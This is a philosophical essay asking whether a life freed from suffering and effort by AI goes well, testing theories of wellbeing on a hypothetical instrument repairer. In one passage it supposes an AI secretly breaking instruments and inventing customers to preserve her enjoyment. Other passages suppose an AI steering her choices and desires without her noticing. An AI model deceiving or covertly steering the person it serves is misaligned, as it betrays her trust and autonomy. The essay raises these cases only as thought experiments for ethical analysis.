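# Does a life optimised for efficiency and freedom from suffering go well for the person living it?

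## What does it mean to ask whether a life goes well for the person living it?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person for its own sake, or how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives "prudential value" as another name for it and contrasts it with the everyday use of the word, which mostly concerns health. Health may be part of how well someone's life goes, but it is hardly the whole. Philosophers disagree about what the rest is (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of things such as knowledge and friendship), and the disagreement matters most when a life has some of these but lacks others. That may be true of a life without pain, drudgery or wasted effort, which people have long worked towards with anaesthetics and washing machines, and now with AI systems that take over mental work. This report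 asks whether such a life would be good for the people who got it.

The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), described a place that came fairly close to offering a life of efficiency and freedom from suffering. The Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake were a town of many thousands, with a college, a chorus of seven hundred, model schools, sports of every kind, soda fountains and daily popular lectures. There was no poverty, drunkenness or crime, and there were no police. James went for a day out of curiosity and liked it so much that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to catch himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" He wanted something "primordial and savage" to set the balance straight.

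James first thought that Chautauqua lacked struggle and danger. Its people were living off a victory that others had won, and "the moment the fruits are being merely eaten, things become ignoble". He feared that the whole civilised world was becoming like Chautauqua. Then, on the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building, and decided that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator" and had missed the courage that ordinary work demands every day. He later conceded that even the Chautauquans must have had some inner stress that he had not seen.

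James did not think hardship alone made a life significant either. He quoted Walter Wyckoff, who had joined a gang of unskilled labourers pulling down buildings at West Point. Wyckoff found the work monotonous, took no pride in it and longed for the signal to stop. James concluded that a significant life needs both an ideal, meaning an aim that the person consciously holds and that is new to them, and the courage and endurance to pursue it.

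The story is weak evidence that a life without suffering goes badly, and James himself supplies most of the reasons. He enjoyed the week and felt relieved only afterwards. He was also a visitor, and he reports nothing that a Chautauquan said about living there. In his previous lecture he had warned against judging a life from the outside, using the example of the naturalist W. H. Hudson, who rode out day after day into a grey stretch of Patagonia where there was nothing to shoot and little to see. An onlooker would have called those hours vacant, but Hudson went to them as one goes to a festival. An outsider can also make the opposite mistake, since a cheerful town may hide a good deal of misery from someone who stays a week.

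James was also asking a different question from the one a Chautauquan might want answered. His test of significance is whether a life earns "the spectator's admiration". He allows that a life of ideals without effort may contain inner joy, but sets that joy aside as a private matter. Yet how a life goes for the person living it is largely a private matter in that sense. James could therefore be right about which lives deserve admiration without addressing wellbeing.

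James comes closer to the point near the end, when he quotes the judge and essayist Fitzjames Stephen. Stephen imagined ships so large and steady that passengers would cross the Atlantic without feeling they had left land, and lives that passed in the same way, without a care or a pang. Such people would have a pleasant voyage and good conversation, but they would not know the ocean as people who had crossed it in small boats did. Stephen's complaint is that the passengers miss something, even if they never notice. James did not think progress would bring this about, because he believed people would still find some ideal that called for endurance, whatever their outward conditions. But he was discussing a fairer distribution of wealth, not a machine that could do all the enduring and attempting on a person's behalf.

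### Three questions about one life

James's verdict combines questions that later philosophers separate. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton distinguishes whether my life is going well for me, whether it is morally good, and whether it is meaningful. The first two questions can have different answers. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive the money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves open whether giving it was good for the donor. Similarly, a woman of outstanding virtue can have a life full of pain and betrayal.

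We would judge Charles Darwin's life differently on its meaning, its morality and how good it was for him. Darwin found in later life that years of scientific work had destroyed his taste for poetry. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought the loss was obviously worth it, since nobody would give up the origin of species so that its discoverer could go on enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin was less sure. He told one of his daughters that if he had his life over again he would read a few lines of poetry every day, and that he wished he had not "let his mind go to rot so". Hammerton thinks both men were right, because they were answering different questions. Darwin's work gave his life great meaning, but the narrowness that came with it made his life less good for him than it could have been. His loss of poetry hardly matters morally, because it wronged nobody.

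That reading assumes that a balanced set of goods is better for a person than a lopsided set of the same size, and sometimes better than a somewhat larger one. Hammerton takes this idea from Thomas Hurka, and not everyone will accept it. Someone who thinks wellbeing is just pleasure would ask instead how much Darwin enjoyed studying barnacles and how much he minded losing his taste for poetry. The distinction between meaning and wellbeing is also disputed. Ben Bradley, whom Hammerton quotes, suspects that people who worry about meaning are really worrying that their lives lack some part of wellbeing, because theories of both keep appealing to the same goods.

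The distinctions still limit what an argument can establish. Suppose someone shows that a perfectly comfortable life is meaningless, or that it is selfish to live one while others go hungry. To conclude that the life is bad for the person living it, they would also have to defend the premise that meaning or virtue is part of what is good for a person.

One can ask how well someone is doing on a given day or how well their whole life goes. Some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the good moments add up to the same total. The life an AI might arrange for someone would last for decades, so a pleasant first month is little evidence that the whole life will go well.

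### Suffering, and when it is unnecessary

Brady (2021), in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, summarises his definition of suffering as "unpleasantness that we mind". A runner may not mind the burning in her legs, but she would probably mind a migraine. The review of Brady's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Suffering and Virtue*, gives the full definition, on which a person suffers when she has a sensation she wants to be without, which makes the experience unpleasant, and also wants that whole unpleasant experience to stop. The reviewer notes that one can therefore relieve suffering by ending either the sensation or the person's desire to be without it. For a toothache, the choice hardly matters so long as the tooth is sound. But if someone is distressed by how her employer treats her, it matters a great deal whether the treatment stops or she stops minding it.

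Suffering in this sense is always felt. A man whose friends despise him behind his back does not suffer from it until he finds out, though his life may be going worse than he thinks. A life without suffering may therefore still contain something bad.

Whether suffering could ever be worth having depends on what kind of value it might have. A thing has final value, which many philosophers call intrinsic value, if it is good for its own sake. It has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives wealth as an example of something with only instrumental value.

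A thing can also matter as a constitutive part of some good, which means that nothing without it would count as that good. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, used this relation to explain how Aristotle could say that people seek certain activities both for their own sake and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for a happy or flourishing life. The activities make up such a life, so a person who chooses them for its sake is not using them as a means to something else. Similarly, copying crossword answers from the back page fills the grid but does not solve the puzzle, because working out the clues is part of solving it. We therefore lose nothing by replacing a mere means with an easier one that gives the same result, but if we remove a constitutive part, we lose the good as well.

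Nearly everyone opposes unnecessary suffering, but that agreement settles little. If "unnecessary" suffering means suffering that serves no good, then removing it is good almost by definition, apart from any side effects. Brady, whose book defends the value of suffering, grants that much of it has no value at all and that we should do what we can to relieve it. He also holds that "for creatures like us" a good life is impossible without some suffering, because virtue cannot develop without it. A hedonist, who thinks that wellbeing is only the balance of pleasure over pain, can also oppose unnecessary suffering and still disagree with Brady about many cases. They disagree about which goods need suffering and how much those goods are worth.

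Suffering is unnecessary if someone could remove it without the sufferer losing anything worth more to her than the relief. Two years of sciatica might teach a person real patience, but she might still have been better off with neither the pain nor the patience.

On this definition, which suffering counts as unnecessary also depends on what people are able to do. Having a tooth out had to hurt until dentists had anaesthetics. Pain that is useful only as a means becomes unnecessary once something else does the same job, so a sufficiently capable AI would make a great deal of suffering unnecessary. Two kinds might still be necessary. One is suffering that is part of some good, as grief may be part of having loved someone. The other is suffering that human beings, given how they are built, need in order to become brave or wise. Brady's claim about virtue concerns this second kind.

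### What efficiency measures

Efficiency means reaching a given end using the least time, effort or resources. We can't measure it until we have chosen the end, because a route is efficient or wasteful only as a way of getting to a particular place. Measuring efficiency therefore doesn't help us choose between ends, and even an excellent planner can help people reach ends that leave them worse off.

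A harder problem comes from activities that people do for their own sake. At the start of *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle distinguishes goals that are themselves activities from goals that are products beyond the activity. The shipbuilder's goal is a ship, and in such cases, he says, the product matters more than the work. A yard that builds the same ship in half the time has therefore improved. But in a letter that James quotes, Walt Whitman describes how he liked to spend an afternoon riding beside a driver friend on a Broadway stage, from 23rd Street to Bowling Green and back, three miles each way, to look at the crowds and the shop windows. Judged as transport, the trip was a waste, since it left him where he had started, and he could have achieved the same result more efficiently by staying at home.

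To make an activity more efficient, we first have to know what the person wants from it. An engineer might say that Whitman wanted the pleasure of watching the street, and that he could look for ways to get it with less time or effort. That may be right, but it assumes he wanted the pleasure rather than the street itself or his friend's company, and the engineer couldn't have learned that by measuring time or effort. Many activities also have mixed aims. Someone making a stew may want dinner, an hour at the chopping board, or both in proportions that change from one evening to the next, so a helper would need to know what she wants that evening.

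### One life in three versions

Marion Keogh is fifty-three and repairs violins and cellos in a rented workshop behind a bakery. Back pain wakes her before six most mornings, and about twice a month she spends the day in a dark room with a migraine. She has spent three weeks so far on a cello with a cracked front, partly because she spoiled her first attempt at the repair. Invoices, laundry and a long quarrel with an insurer take up most of the rest of her day. On Thursdays she cooks for her father, who is eighty-four and can no longer manage a stove. Her mother died in the spring. She is wondering whether to give up the workshop for a salaried job at a museum two hundred miles away, and whether to answer a letter from her brother, whom she has not spoken to for six years.

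In the *relief* version of Marion's life, an AI finds a treatment that ends her migraines and back trouble, and it handles the invoices, the laundry and the insurer. She still mends the cello, cooks on Thursdays and makes up her own mind about the museum and her brother. Whether the AI should also remove her grief for her mother depends on whether that grief is unnecessary, and people who agree that the AI should end the migraines may well disagree about that.

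In the *replacement* version, the AI also does the work she cares about. Machines under its control close the crack in an afternoon, more neatly than she could. Her father gets good company and a better dinner than hers every night. Marion can pick up a gouge if she wants to, but no customer is waiting for her to do so. She still decides how to spend her days and where to live.

In the *direction* version, the AI makes those decisions too. It decides about the museum, drafts the reply to her brother, and chooses what she reads and whom she sees on Friday. It does not force her, but it makes the arrangements before she has had to think about them, and she goes along with them.

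Each version adds one change to the one before, so the difference between relief and replacement is effort, and the difference between replacement and direction is choice. The line between chores and work that matters is Marion's own. Another woman might loathe cooking for her father and find satisfaction in winning a dispute with an insurer. If an AI dealt with the insurer and left her the cooking, as in the relief version, it would take away the work that matters to her and leave her the chore.

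The example also assumes that the AI never breaks down or misreads a scan, that its makers built it to serve only Marion's good, and that it will remain available once she depends on it. Real systems offer no such guarantees, and their failures are reason enough for caution, but including those failures here would obscure the question of whether the life itself goes well. If Marion's life goes badly in the direction version because the AI picked the wrong job for her, a better AI would solve the problem. The harder question is whether her life could still lack something if the AI picked the right job every time.

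We can suppose that an AI is competent in the sense that it knows the facts about Marion and accurately predicts what each option would bring her. But to say that it also picks what is best for her, we need a standard of what is best for her, and that standard is in dispute.

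## What do the main theories of wellbeing say about this life?

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what is best for a person like Marion, and AIs that followed different theories would sometimes act differently. *Theories of well-being* (2023), a chapter of An Introduction to Utilitarianism, suggests that whether our descendants live in a utopia or a dystopia may depend on which theory is correct.

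According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of wellbeing has to explain both which things are good for people and what makes them good. Two philosophers may agree that an evening of music was good for Marion, one because it was pleasant and the other because she had wanted to go. In most lives these explanations lead to similar judgements, since people tend to enjoy what they want. The judgements would differ if an AI could give Marion the enjoyment without the thing she wanted, or the thing she wanted without the enjoyment.

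*Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) divides theories by the role they give to a person's attitudes. On a subjective theory, something can be good in itself for Marion only if she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting or liking it, or if it is itself a favourable attitude, such as being happy about her work. On an objective theory, at least one thing that is good in itself for her need not involve any such attitude. An AI that followed a subjective theory could therefore improve Marion's life by changing either her circumstances or her attitudes so that the two match. Much of the disagreement over the replacement and direction cases is about whether changing her attitudes would really make her better off.

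### Hedonism

Hedonists think only pleasure and pain directly affect how well a life goes. Alex Gregory's handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) puts the theory more exactly: "all and only positive experiences are good for you", and all and only negative experiences are bad for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* separates this theory from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Hedonists count the pleasure of a difficult repair as much as an equal pleasure from cake, and they don't recommend a life of drink and late nights.

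The main argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person if it never affected her experience. Hedonism would also make wellbeing simple to calculate if we could put numbers on pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, measured both by their intensity and duration. To find Marion's wellbeing, we would multiply the intensity of each pleasure by its duration, add up the results, and subtract the total for her pains, calculated the same way.

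That calculation leads to trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks us to imagine a soul in heaven who can have either eighty years of a fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, with a very faint pleasure that lasts as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration count, some length of oyster life must be better than the human one. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, though some are willing to accept it. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid the problem by adding quality as a third measure, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of animal pleasure. Critics reply that if quality adds value without adding pleasantness, Mill has let in a good other than pleasure. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would simulate any life a person liked, is the best-known objection to hedonism, and it needs a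 section to itself.)

In *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Feldman (2004) defends a hedonism on which the pleasure that matters is an attitude. For example, Marion takes pleasure in the fact that the cello is playing again, whatever sensations she has at the time. Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a sensation, but the pleasures of eating a hamburger and playing water polo have no obvious sensation in common.

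This matters in the replacement case because pleasures of this kind have objects, and the AI would remove some of those objects. Marion can't take pleasure in having closed the crack herself if she knows that a machine closed it. She might still enjoy the sound of the instrument, or find something else to enjoy. A hedonist of this kind would ask only whether she enjoys the new things as much as she enjoyed the old ones.

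Any hedonist would readily endorse relief, because the migraines, the back pain and the tedium of the insurer's letters are all bad. A hedonist would also want the AI to take away Marion's grief for her mother, unless losing it would reduce her pleasure more than her pain. On this view, replacement and direction are good for her if they leave her feeling better over her whole life than she would have felt otherwise.

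### Why a hedonist might leave her the cello

A hedonist could still object to an AI that aimed directly at Marion's pleasure. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, observed that people often get more pleasure when they aim at something else, which he called the paradox of hedonism. Marion could not lose herself in a repair if she kept checking how much she was enjoying it. Sidgwick thought a sensible hedonist could still pursue pleasure by keeping the goal partly out of sight.

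The paradox gives Marion a reason not to pursue her own pleasure, but it doesn't obviously give the AI a reason not to pursue it for her. In the direction version, the AI does all the calculating, so she can become absorbed in whatever it has arranged. If self-consciousness is the whole problem, direction might solve it.

A hedonist has a better case against replacing Marion's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people probably get more pleasure from an activity if they believe it is valuable apart from the pleasure. Marion may enjoy mending a cello partly because a cellist needs it back by Friday. Once she knows that a machine could do the job better in an afternoon, the repair may feel like a way of passing the time. A hedonist could then advise the AI to leave her the work, even if it takes her three weeks and she spoils her first attempt.

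But that advice depends entirely on how Marion reacts, and a clever enough AI could preserve her pleasure in another way. Suppose it cracked a few old instruments and invented customers for them. If Marion never found out and enjoyed every repair, a hedonist would have no objection on her behalf. Anyone who thinks she would still be missing something needs a reason from outside hedonism.

### Getting what one wants

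According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. Marion can satisfy a desire to mend the cello even though her customers are invented, but she can't satisfy her desire to be useful to a musician.

Peter Railton wrote that what is good for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Otherwise we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this the resonance constraint, or the endorsement requirement. Desire theory meets it easily, because wanting something already involves finding it attractive to some degree.

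The standard difficulty for desire theories is that people want things that seem to do them no good, and desire theorists have revised the theory several times in response. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If more satisfied desires always made a life better, becoming addicted would improve a person's life, because each dose would satisfy a strong desire. Desire theorists can reply that desires about one's life as a whole take priority, and that most people want not to live as addicts.

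Another case is a problem for that reply. A young man raised in a monastery could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life is like and chooses to remain a monk. His desire is about his whole life, yet he might be better off as a gardener. Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would keep if she knew the relevant facts.

Heathwood thinks that desire theorists may be too quick to abandon actual desires. Suppose someone badly wants a dish that, unknown to him, will make him ill. Eating it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to be free of pain, so a theory that counts actual desires implies that the meal is bad for him overall. The theory implies only that getting the dish is good in itself, which is easier to believe.

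Whether replacement is good for Marion depends on what she wants. If she wants the cello mended, the AI satisfies her desire sooner than she could, but if she wants to mend it herself, the AI's work leaves that desire unsatisfied, however good the result. The same goes for direction. She may only want the right answer about the museum job, or she may want to decide for herself.

Parfit's drug also suggests a worry about an AI that steers Marion's desires. It could give her a new desire each morning by choosing what she read and whom she saw, then satisfy that desire by lunch. A desire theorist could call this bad for her if she wanted not to live that way, but only while she still had that want.

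### Being satisfied with one's life

Life-satisfaction theories judge a life by how the person living it regards it. They belong to a family of theories on which, according to Sumner (1992), a person's life goes well for her if and only if she experiences it, or its main ingredients, "as agreeable or satisfying". Hedonism belongs to the same family. Sumner preferred a version based on the person's satisfaction with her life as a whole, which he developed in a later book. Psychologists measure something similar when they ask people to rate statements such as "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life."

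One attraction of the theory is that Marion decides how much her work matters compared with her comfort. Her judgement of her life can also differ from her moods. The Happier Lives Institute cites findings that a high income affects people's satisfaction with their lives more than it affects how they feel from moment to moment.

The same source describes two problems. The first is that dogs have no view of how their lives are going overall, yet a dog's life can surely go well or badly. The second is what the philosopher Michael Plant calls "automaximisation". He argues that people who choose the standards for their own lives could make them go as well as possible by choosing trivial standards, such as having hair.

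Sumner's later theory partly addresses this problem because it requires a person's satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. Marion's contentment in the direction version would count towards her wellbeing if she understood her situation and had become content through her own judgement, but not if the AI had talked her into it.

### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common entries, and many lists include pleasure too. Heathwood discusses an example from Thomas Nagel that shows the theory's appeal. An intelligent man suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he still has. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune, mainly for the man himself, even though he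 doesn't mind his condition.

The example resembles the direction case because in both, someone else looks after a contented person's needs. But Marion, unlike the person in the example, keeps her intelligence. So the example shows at most that contentment and satisfied desires are not enough for a life to go well, not that accepting someone else's choices is itself a misfortune.

Heathwood also gives an example against objective list theories. Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't care about any of it, never will, and finds no use for it. If knowledge is good for people whatever their attitudes, Henry is better off, which many people find hard to accept.

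Perfectionists offer an explanation of why some things belong on the list and others don't. They hold that a thing is good for a person if it develops or exercises characteristic human capacities. Philippa Foot compared this with what is good for a cactus, which is whatever makes it a flourishing cactus. Thomas Hurka, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with recently developing the view, has also questioned whether "good for" picks out a distinct kind of value.

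The usual objection to perfectionism is that a good specimen of a human being may not have a life that is good for her. Perfectionists also give an odd account of pain, on which it is bad because it stops people from using their abilities. Marion's migraines stop her from using her skills, but a migraine would also be bad for her on a day she had planned to spend in bed, seemingly because it hurts.

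On either theory, Marion loses an achievement and stops using a skill through replacement, and later enjoyment can't simply cancel that loss. The size of the loss depends on whether an achievement needs effort and on what she does with her free time. A list theorist will object to direction in itself only if autonomy is on the list. A perfectionist is more likely to object, because deciding how to live is plausibly a characteristic human capacity.

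### Goods that a person must also care about

Hybrid theories combine the two approaches. On a typical version, something benefits a person only if it is worth having regardless of her attitudes and she also enjoys or wants it. Henry's knowledge of insects then does not benefit him, and a pointless activity does not benefit someone who loves it. John Rawls imagined a person whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. A hybrid theorist can agree with Railton that a person's good must engage him and still deny that the grass-counter has an excellent life.

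It seems wrong to say that a grass-counter who loves his days and has nothing else gets no benefit from them. A hybrid theorist can soften the theory by treating pleasure itself as worth having, but must then accept that counting grass benefits the grass-counter.

Marion's repairs meet both conditions, since they are skilled and useful and she loves them. On a hybrid theory, replacement therefore takes something from her unless an equally worthwhile occupation engages her as much. Direction is harder to judge. An AI that led her towards worthwhile things and helped her enjoy them would meet both conditions, unless making her own decisions is one of the worthwhile things she cares about.

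A recent theory gives more weight to a person's own activity. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes a 2026 chapter by Jason Raibley and Valerie Tiberius, who hold that wellbeing consists most basically in having values and realising them through one's own agency. They define valuing something as caring about it without inner conflict, so that one's motives, judgements and feelings agree. On this theory, Marion's own values determine what is good for her, but she must realise them herself. An AI can only remove what stops her, as it does in the relief case.

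The emphasis on agency conflicts with Heathwood's point that people seem to benefit when a team they support wins, although they did nothing to bring it about. If so, Marion might also benefit a little when a machine rescues an instrument she loves.

### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that Marion hates the pain and the paperwork and cares about doing her own work, as in the example.

| Theory | Relief | Replacement | Direction |
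|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good: she has less pain and tedium | Good if she enjoys her days more without the work; bad if she enjoys them less | Good if the AI's choices bring her more pleasure than her own would |
| Desire theory (actual desires) | Good: she wants the pain and chores gone | Bad in one way while she wants to do the work herself; no loss on that score once she stops | Bad in one way while she wants to decide for herself; otherwise good if she gets what she wants |
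| Desire theory (informed desires) | Good: no further fact would make her want a migraine | Bad in one way if she would still want the work, knowing how well the AI does it | Uncertain: it depends on what she would want with full information, and on whether the AI's influence counts against a desire |
| Life satisfaction | Good: she has less to be dissatisfied with | Good if she is more satisfied with her life without the work | Good if she is more satisfied; on Sumner's later view, only if her satisfaction is informed and autonomous |
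| Objective list | Good: she has less pain and more time for other goods | Bad in one way: she loses an achievement, though other goods may make up for it | Bad in one way if autonomy is on the list; otherwise good if it brings her more of the listed goods |
| Perfectionism | Good: pain and drudgery get in the way of her capacities | Bad unless she uses her capacities elsewhere | Bad: she stops exercising her judgement about how to live |
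| Hybrid | Good: she welcomes the freedom and can use it for worthwhile things | Bad unless something as worthwhile comes to engage her as much | Good if she comes to enjoy worthwhile things, unless choosing is one of the goods she cares about |
| Value fulfilment | Good: it removes obstacles to what she values | Bad: the AI achieves what she values without her | Bad: she no longer realises her values through her own agency |

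All the theories imply that relief from the pain and the chores is good for a person. A migraine, for example, hurts, nobody wants it, and it stops a person from doing other things. The theories don't all agree about relieving Marion's grief, since a desire theorist would leave it alone if Marion wanted to keep it.

The theories' verdicts on replacement and direction depend on different facts. For the hedonist, the desire theorist and the life-satisfaction theorist, the verdict can change if Marion's feelings, desires or view of her life change, even if the workshop, the machines and her father's dinners stay the same. The list theorist and the perfectionist look first at what she does with her days.

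None of these verdicts justifies the AI in imposing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference with their choices. For example, one can believe that Marion's life would be better with direction and also that nobody may direct it without her consent.

Philosophers are not close to agreeing on a theory of wellbeing, so a designer who picked one for an AI would be taking a side in a live dispute. Heathwood (2014) wrote that many regarded desire theory as the leading view, especially among utilitarians, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the real contest may be between hedonism and objective lists. Hedonism has fewer supporters than it once had, but Bramble (2016) published a new defence of it against the experience machine, the resonance constraint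 and the charge that it is a philosophy fit for swine. Ben Bradley, who has also defended hedonism, wrote the chapter on it for the 2026 *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. At a July conference, Moore (2026) was still assessing arguments about whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude, and about whether a benefit has to enter a person's experience or engage her.

### Desires that shrink to fit

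Suppose Marion has lived in the direction version for ten years. The AI has chosen well, and she has gradually stopped wanting to choose. She no longer thinks about mending cellos either. Nobody has deceived or pressured her; her old wishes faded because she had no occasion to act on them. She now has what she wants.

Philosophers call desires of this sort adaptive preferences. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, explained them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire adjusts to what he can get, without his choosing or noticing it, and this spares him frustration. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else, as an injured runner might take up swimming and learn to love it.

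The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so they can appear to be doing well if wellbeing is measured by desire or contentment. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument with examples of women in India who had come to accept violence or poor nutrition as normal. Both proposed looking instead at what people are really able to do and be.

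Marion's desires, like these women's, have shrunk to fit her circumstances, though she is not deprived as they were. She has good food and company, and in the replacement version she could pick up a gouge any afternoon. A desire theorist has to say whether her remaining desires are a fair measure of how her life is going.

One answer is to count them like any other desires. The result then depends on how satisfied desires add up, and *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between* notes that it is unclear whether they count in absolute or relative terms. Suppose Marion has ten equally strong desires and satisfies four. If her wellbeing is the proportion satisfied, the AI could raise it from 40 to 100 per cent by getting her to drop the other six. If it is the number satisfied minus the number frustrated, dropping them would raise it from minus two to four. If only satisfied desires count,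 she gains nothing by dropping the rest, but the AI could raise her score from four to fourteen by giving her ten new desires that are very easy to satisfy. On each method, the AI can improve her score without satisfying any more of her original desires.

A desire theorist might accept this in some cases. The runner who learns to love swimming seems better off than one who spends thirty years longing to run. So the theorist needs a way to distinguish the runner's new desires from Marion's.

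Excluding every desire that someone else helped to cause would exclude too much. Marion, for example, may have first wanted to repair violins because a teacher handed her a broken one. A more promising test, close to Elster's distinction, is whether her own judgement helped to form the desire. But if getting what one wants makes a life go well, it is not obvious why the history of the desire should matter. A theorist who says it does has made autonomy a condition of wellbeing, even if not a separate good.

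We could also count the desires that Marion used to have. At fifty-three she wanted to be running her own life at sixty-three. The philosopher R. M. Hare would have ignored that wish, because he counted a desire only if it was about the time at which the person had it. Heathwood gives an example that supports Hare. A man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches he finds that he hates the idea. Most people would say that he shouldn't go. If his old desire doesn't count, Marion's may not count either.

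An informed-desire theorist would instead judge Marion's life by what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. This helps if her desires depend on ignorance, as the young monk's do. If the AI has never told her that a nearby workshop is looking for a partner, and she would want to join it if she knew, then her present contentment is a poor guide to what is good for her.

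But a person's preferences can adapt even when she is fully informed. Marion could know about the workshop, remember exactly what a repair felt like, understand how the AI had changed her, and still prefer to let it arrange her week. The desire theorist can't reply that a fully informed person would want to choose for herself because choosing is good for people. Heathwood calls this reply "closet objectivism", since the theorist would be assuming an objective good while claiming to rely on desire alone.

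An informed-desire theory can't easily count a desire that Marion has lost, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that on a real desire theory, a person must actually have the desire that is satisfied. An informed-desire theorist can therefore discount some of the desires Marion still has, but can't count her as worse off for lacking work she no longer wants. If the theorist counts her as worse off because she would want the work if she were informed, the encyclopedia would classify the result as an objective list theory that uses desire only to identify what belongs on the list.

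What a fully informed Marion would choose may also depend on her age. At fifty-three she might choose the workshop, and at sixty-three she might choose the life she has. More facts won't settle which of them to consult, because both already have the same facts. If the AI follows the younger woman's choice, the older one has to live with it, and she may find the life dull or even repellent. Railton's wording allows for some gap between what is good for a person and what attracts her now, but the wider the gap a desire theorist accepts, the closer the theory comes to the alienated view of a person's good that Railton was trying to avoid.

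## Could the absence of suffering be all that a good life needs?

All the main theories of wellbeing agree that ending Marion's migraines would be good for her. A few philosophers, some ancient and some recent, go further and claim that once nothing troubles her, her life can't get any better. On their view, company, music and skilled work were good for her only because they kept trouble away. If they are right, it can't matter in itself whether Marion or a machine mends the cello.

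### Epicurus and the limit of pleasure

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) was a hedonist, but he thought pleasure had an upper limit. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he wrote that we do everything in order to be free from pain and fear. Someone who has managed this has nothing left to look for, because people miss pleasure only when its absence hurts. Without pain, "we no longer are in need of pleasure". In *Principal Doctrines*, he added that pleasure reaches this limit when all pain has gone. After that, bodily pleasure can vary but can't increase. A person who has eaten enough bread and then eats sturgeon gets variety but is no better off.

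The theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of pleasure. In Cicero's *De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum*, a dialogue from the first century BCE, an Epicurean named Torquatus explains it with the example of thirst. Drinking gives a thirsty man the "kinetic" pleasure of meeting a need. After drinking, he enjoys the "static" pleasure of no longer needing anything. Epicurus held that no pleasure is greater than the static kind.

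Epicurus recommended a sober life. In the extracts in God and the Good Life's *Epicurus' Letter to Menoeceus*, he says that bread and water give the highest pleasure to a hungry person, and he advises enduring a pain if it brings a greater pleasure later. He also thought mental pain worse than bodily pain, since the body suffers only in the present, while the mind also suffers over the past and future. An AI that cured Marion's back would therefore have done the smaller part of the job. She would still need to stop fearing death and wanting things that no amount of money can secure, which Epicurus thought people achieve by reasoning.

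Torquatus argues that release from pain is gratifying and that whatever gratifies us is a pleasure, so the complete removal of pain must be a pleasure. He also denies that there is any neutral state, because anyone who is aware of their condition must feel either pleasure or pain. A blog note on the passage, *Cicero De Finibus 1.37–8* (2009), raises the possibility that this last claim merely restates what Torquatus is trying to prove. The first argument also has a gap. Marion is delighted on the evening a migraine lifts, but it doesn't follow that its absence still delights her three weeks later.

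### The end of craving

The early Buddhist texts in Pali are about *dukkha*, which is usually translated as "suffering" but also covers the unsatisfactoriness of pleasant things that won't last. In what tradition regards as his first discourse, the Buddha teaches that *dukkha* arises from craving and ends when craving ends, and that a path of ethical conduct, meditation and understanding leads to its end. He names craving for sensual pleasure, for continued existence and for non-existence, so a person who longs to be annihilated still has a craving that causes *dukkha*.

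*Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) cites Daniel Breyer's interpretation of the Pali tradition, in which wellbeing consists in the end of *dukkha* (roughly, suffering) and other things are good for us only if they contribute to it. The texts also describe this goal in positive terms. In one discourse, the monk Sariputta says that *nibbana*, the end of craving, is happiness. When another monk asks how there can be happiness where nothing is felt, Sariputta replies that the absence of feeling is itself the happiness.

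An AI that met each of Marion's wants as it arose would not bring her any closer to this goal, because she would go on craving things, even if she got them sooner. She would also have to practise the path herself, although an AI might teach it to her.

### Satisfied desires and missing ones

The philosopher Christoph Fehige reached a similar view in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), which argued that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, other things being equal. He called this view antifrustrationism. In his best-known example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. She now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good. Peter Singer once made the same point by comparing the creation of a desire to entering a debit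 in a ledger, which satisfying the desire only cancels.

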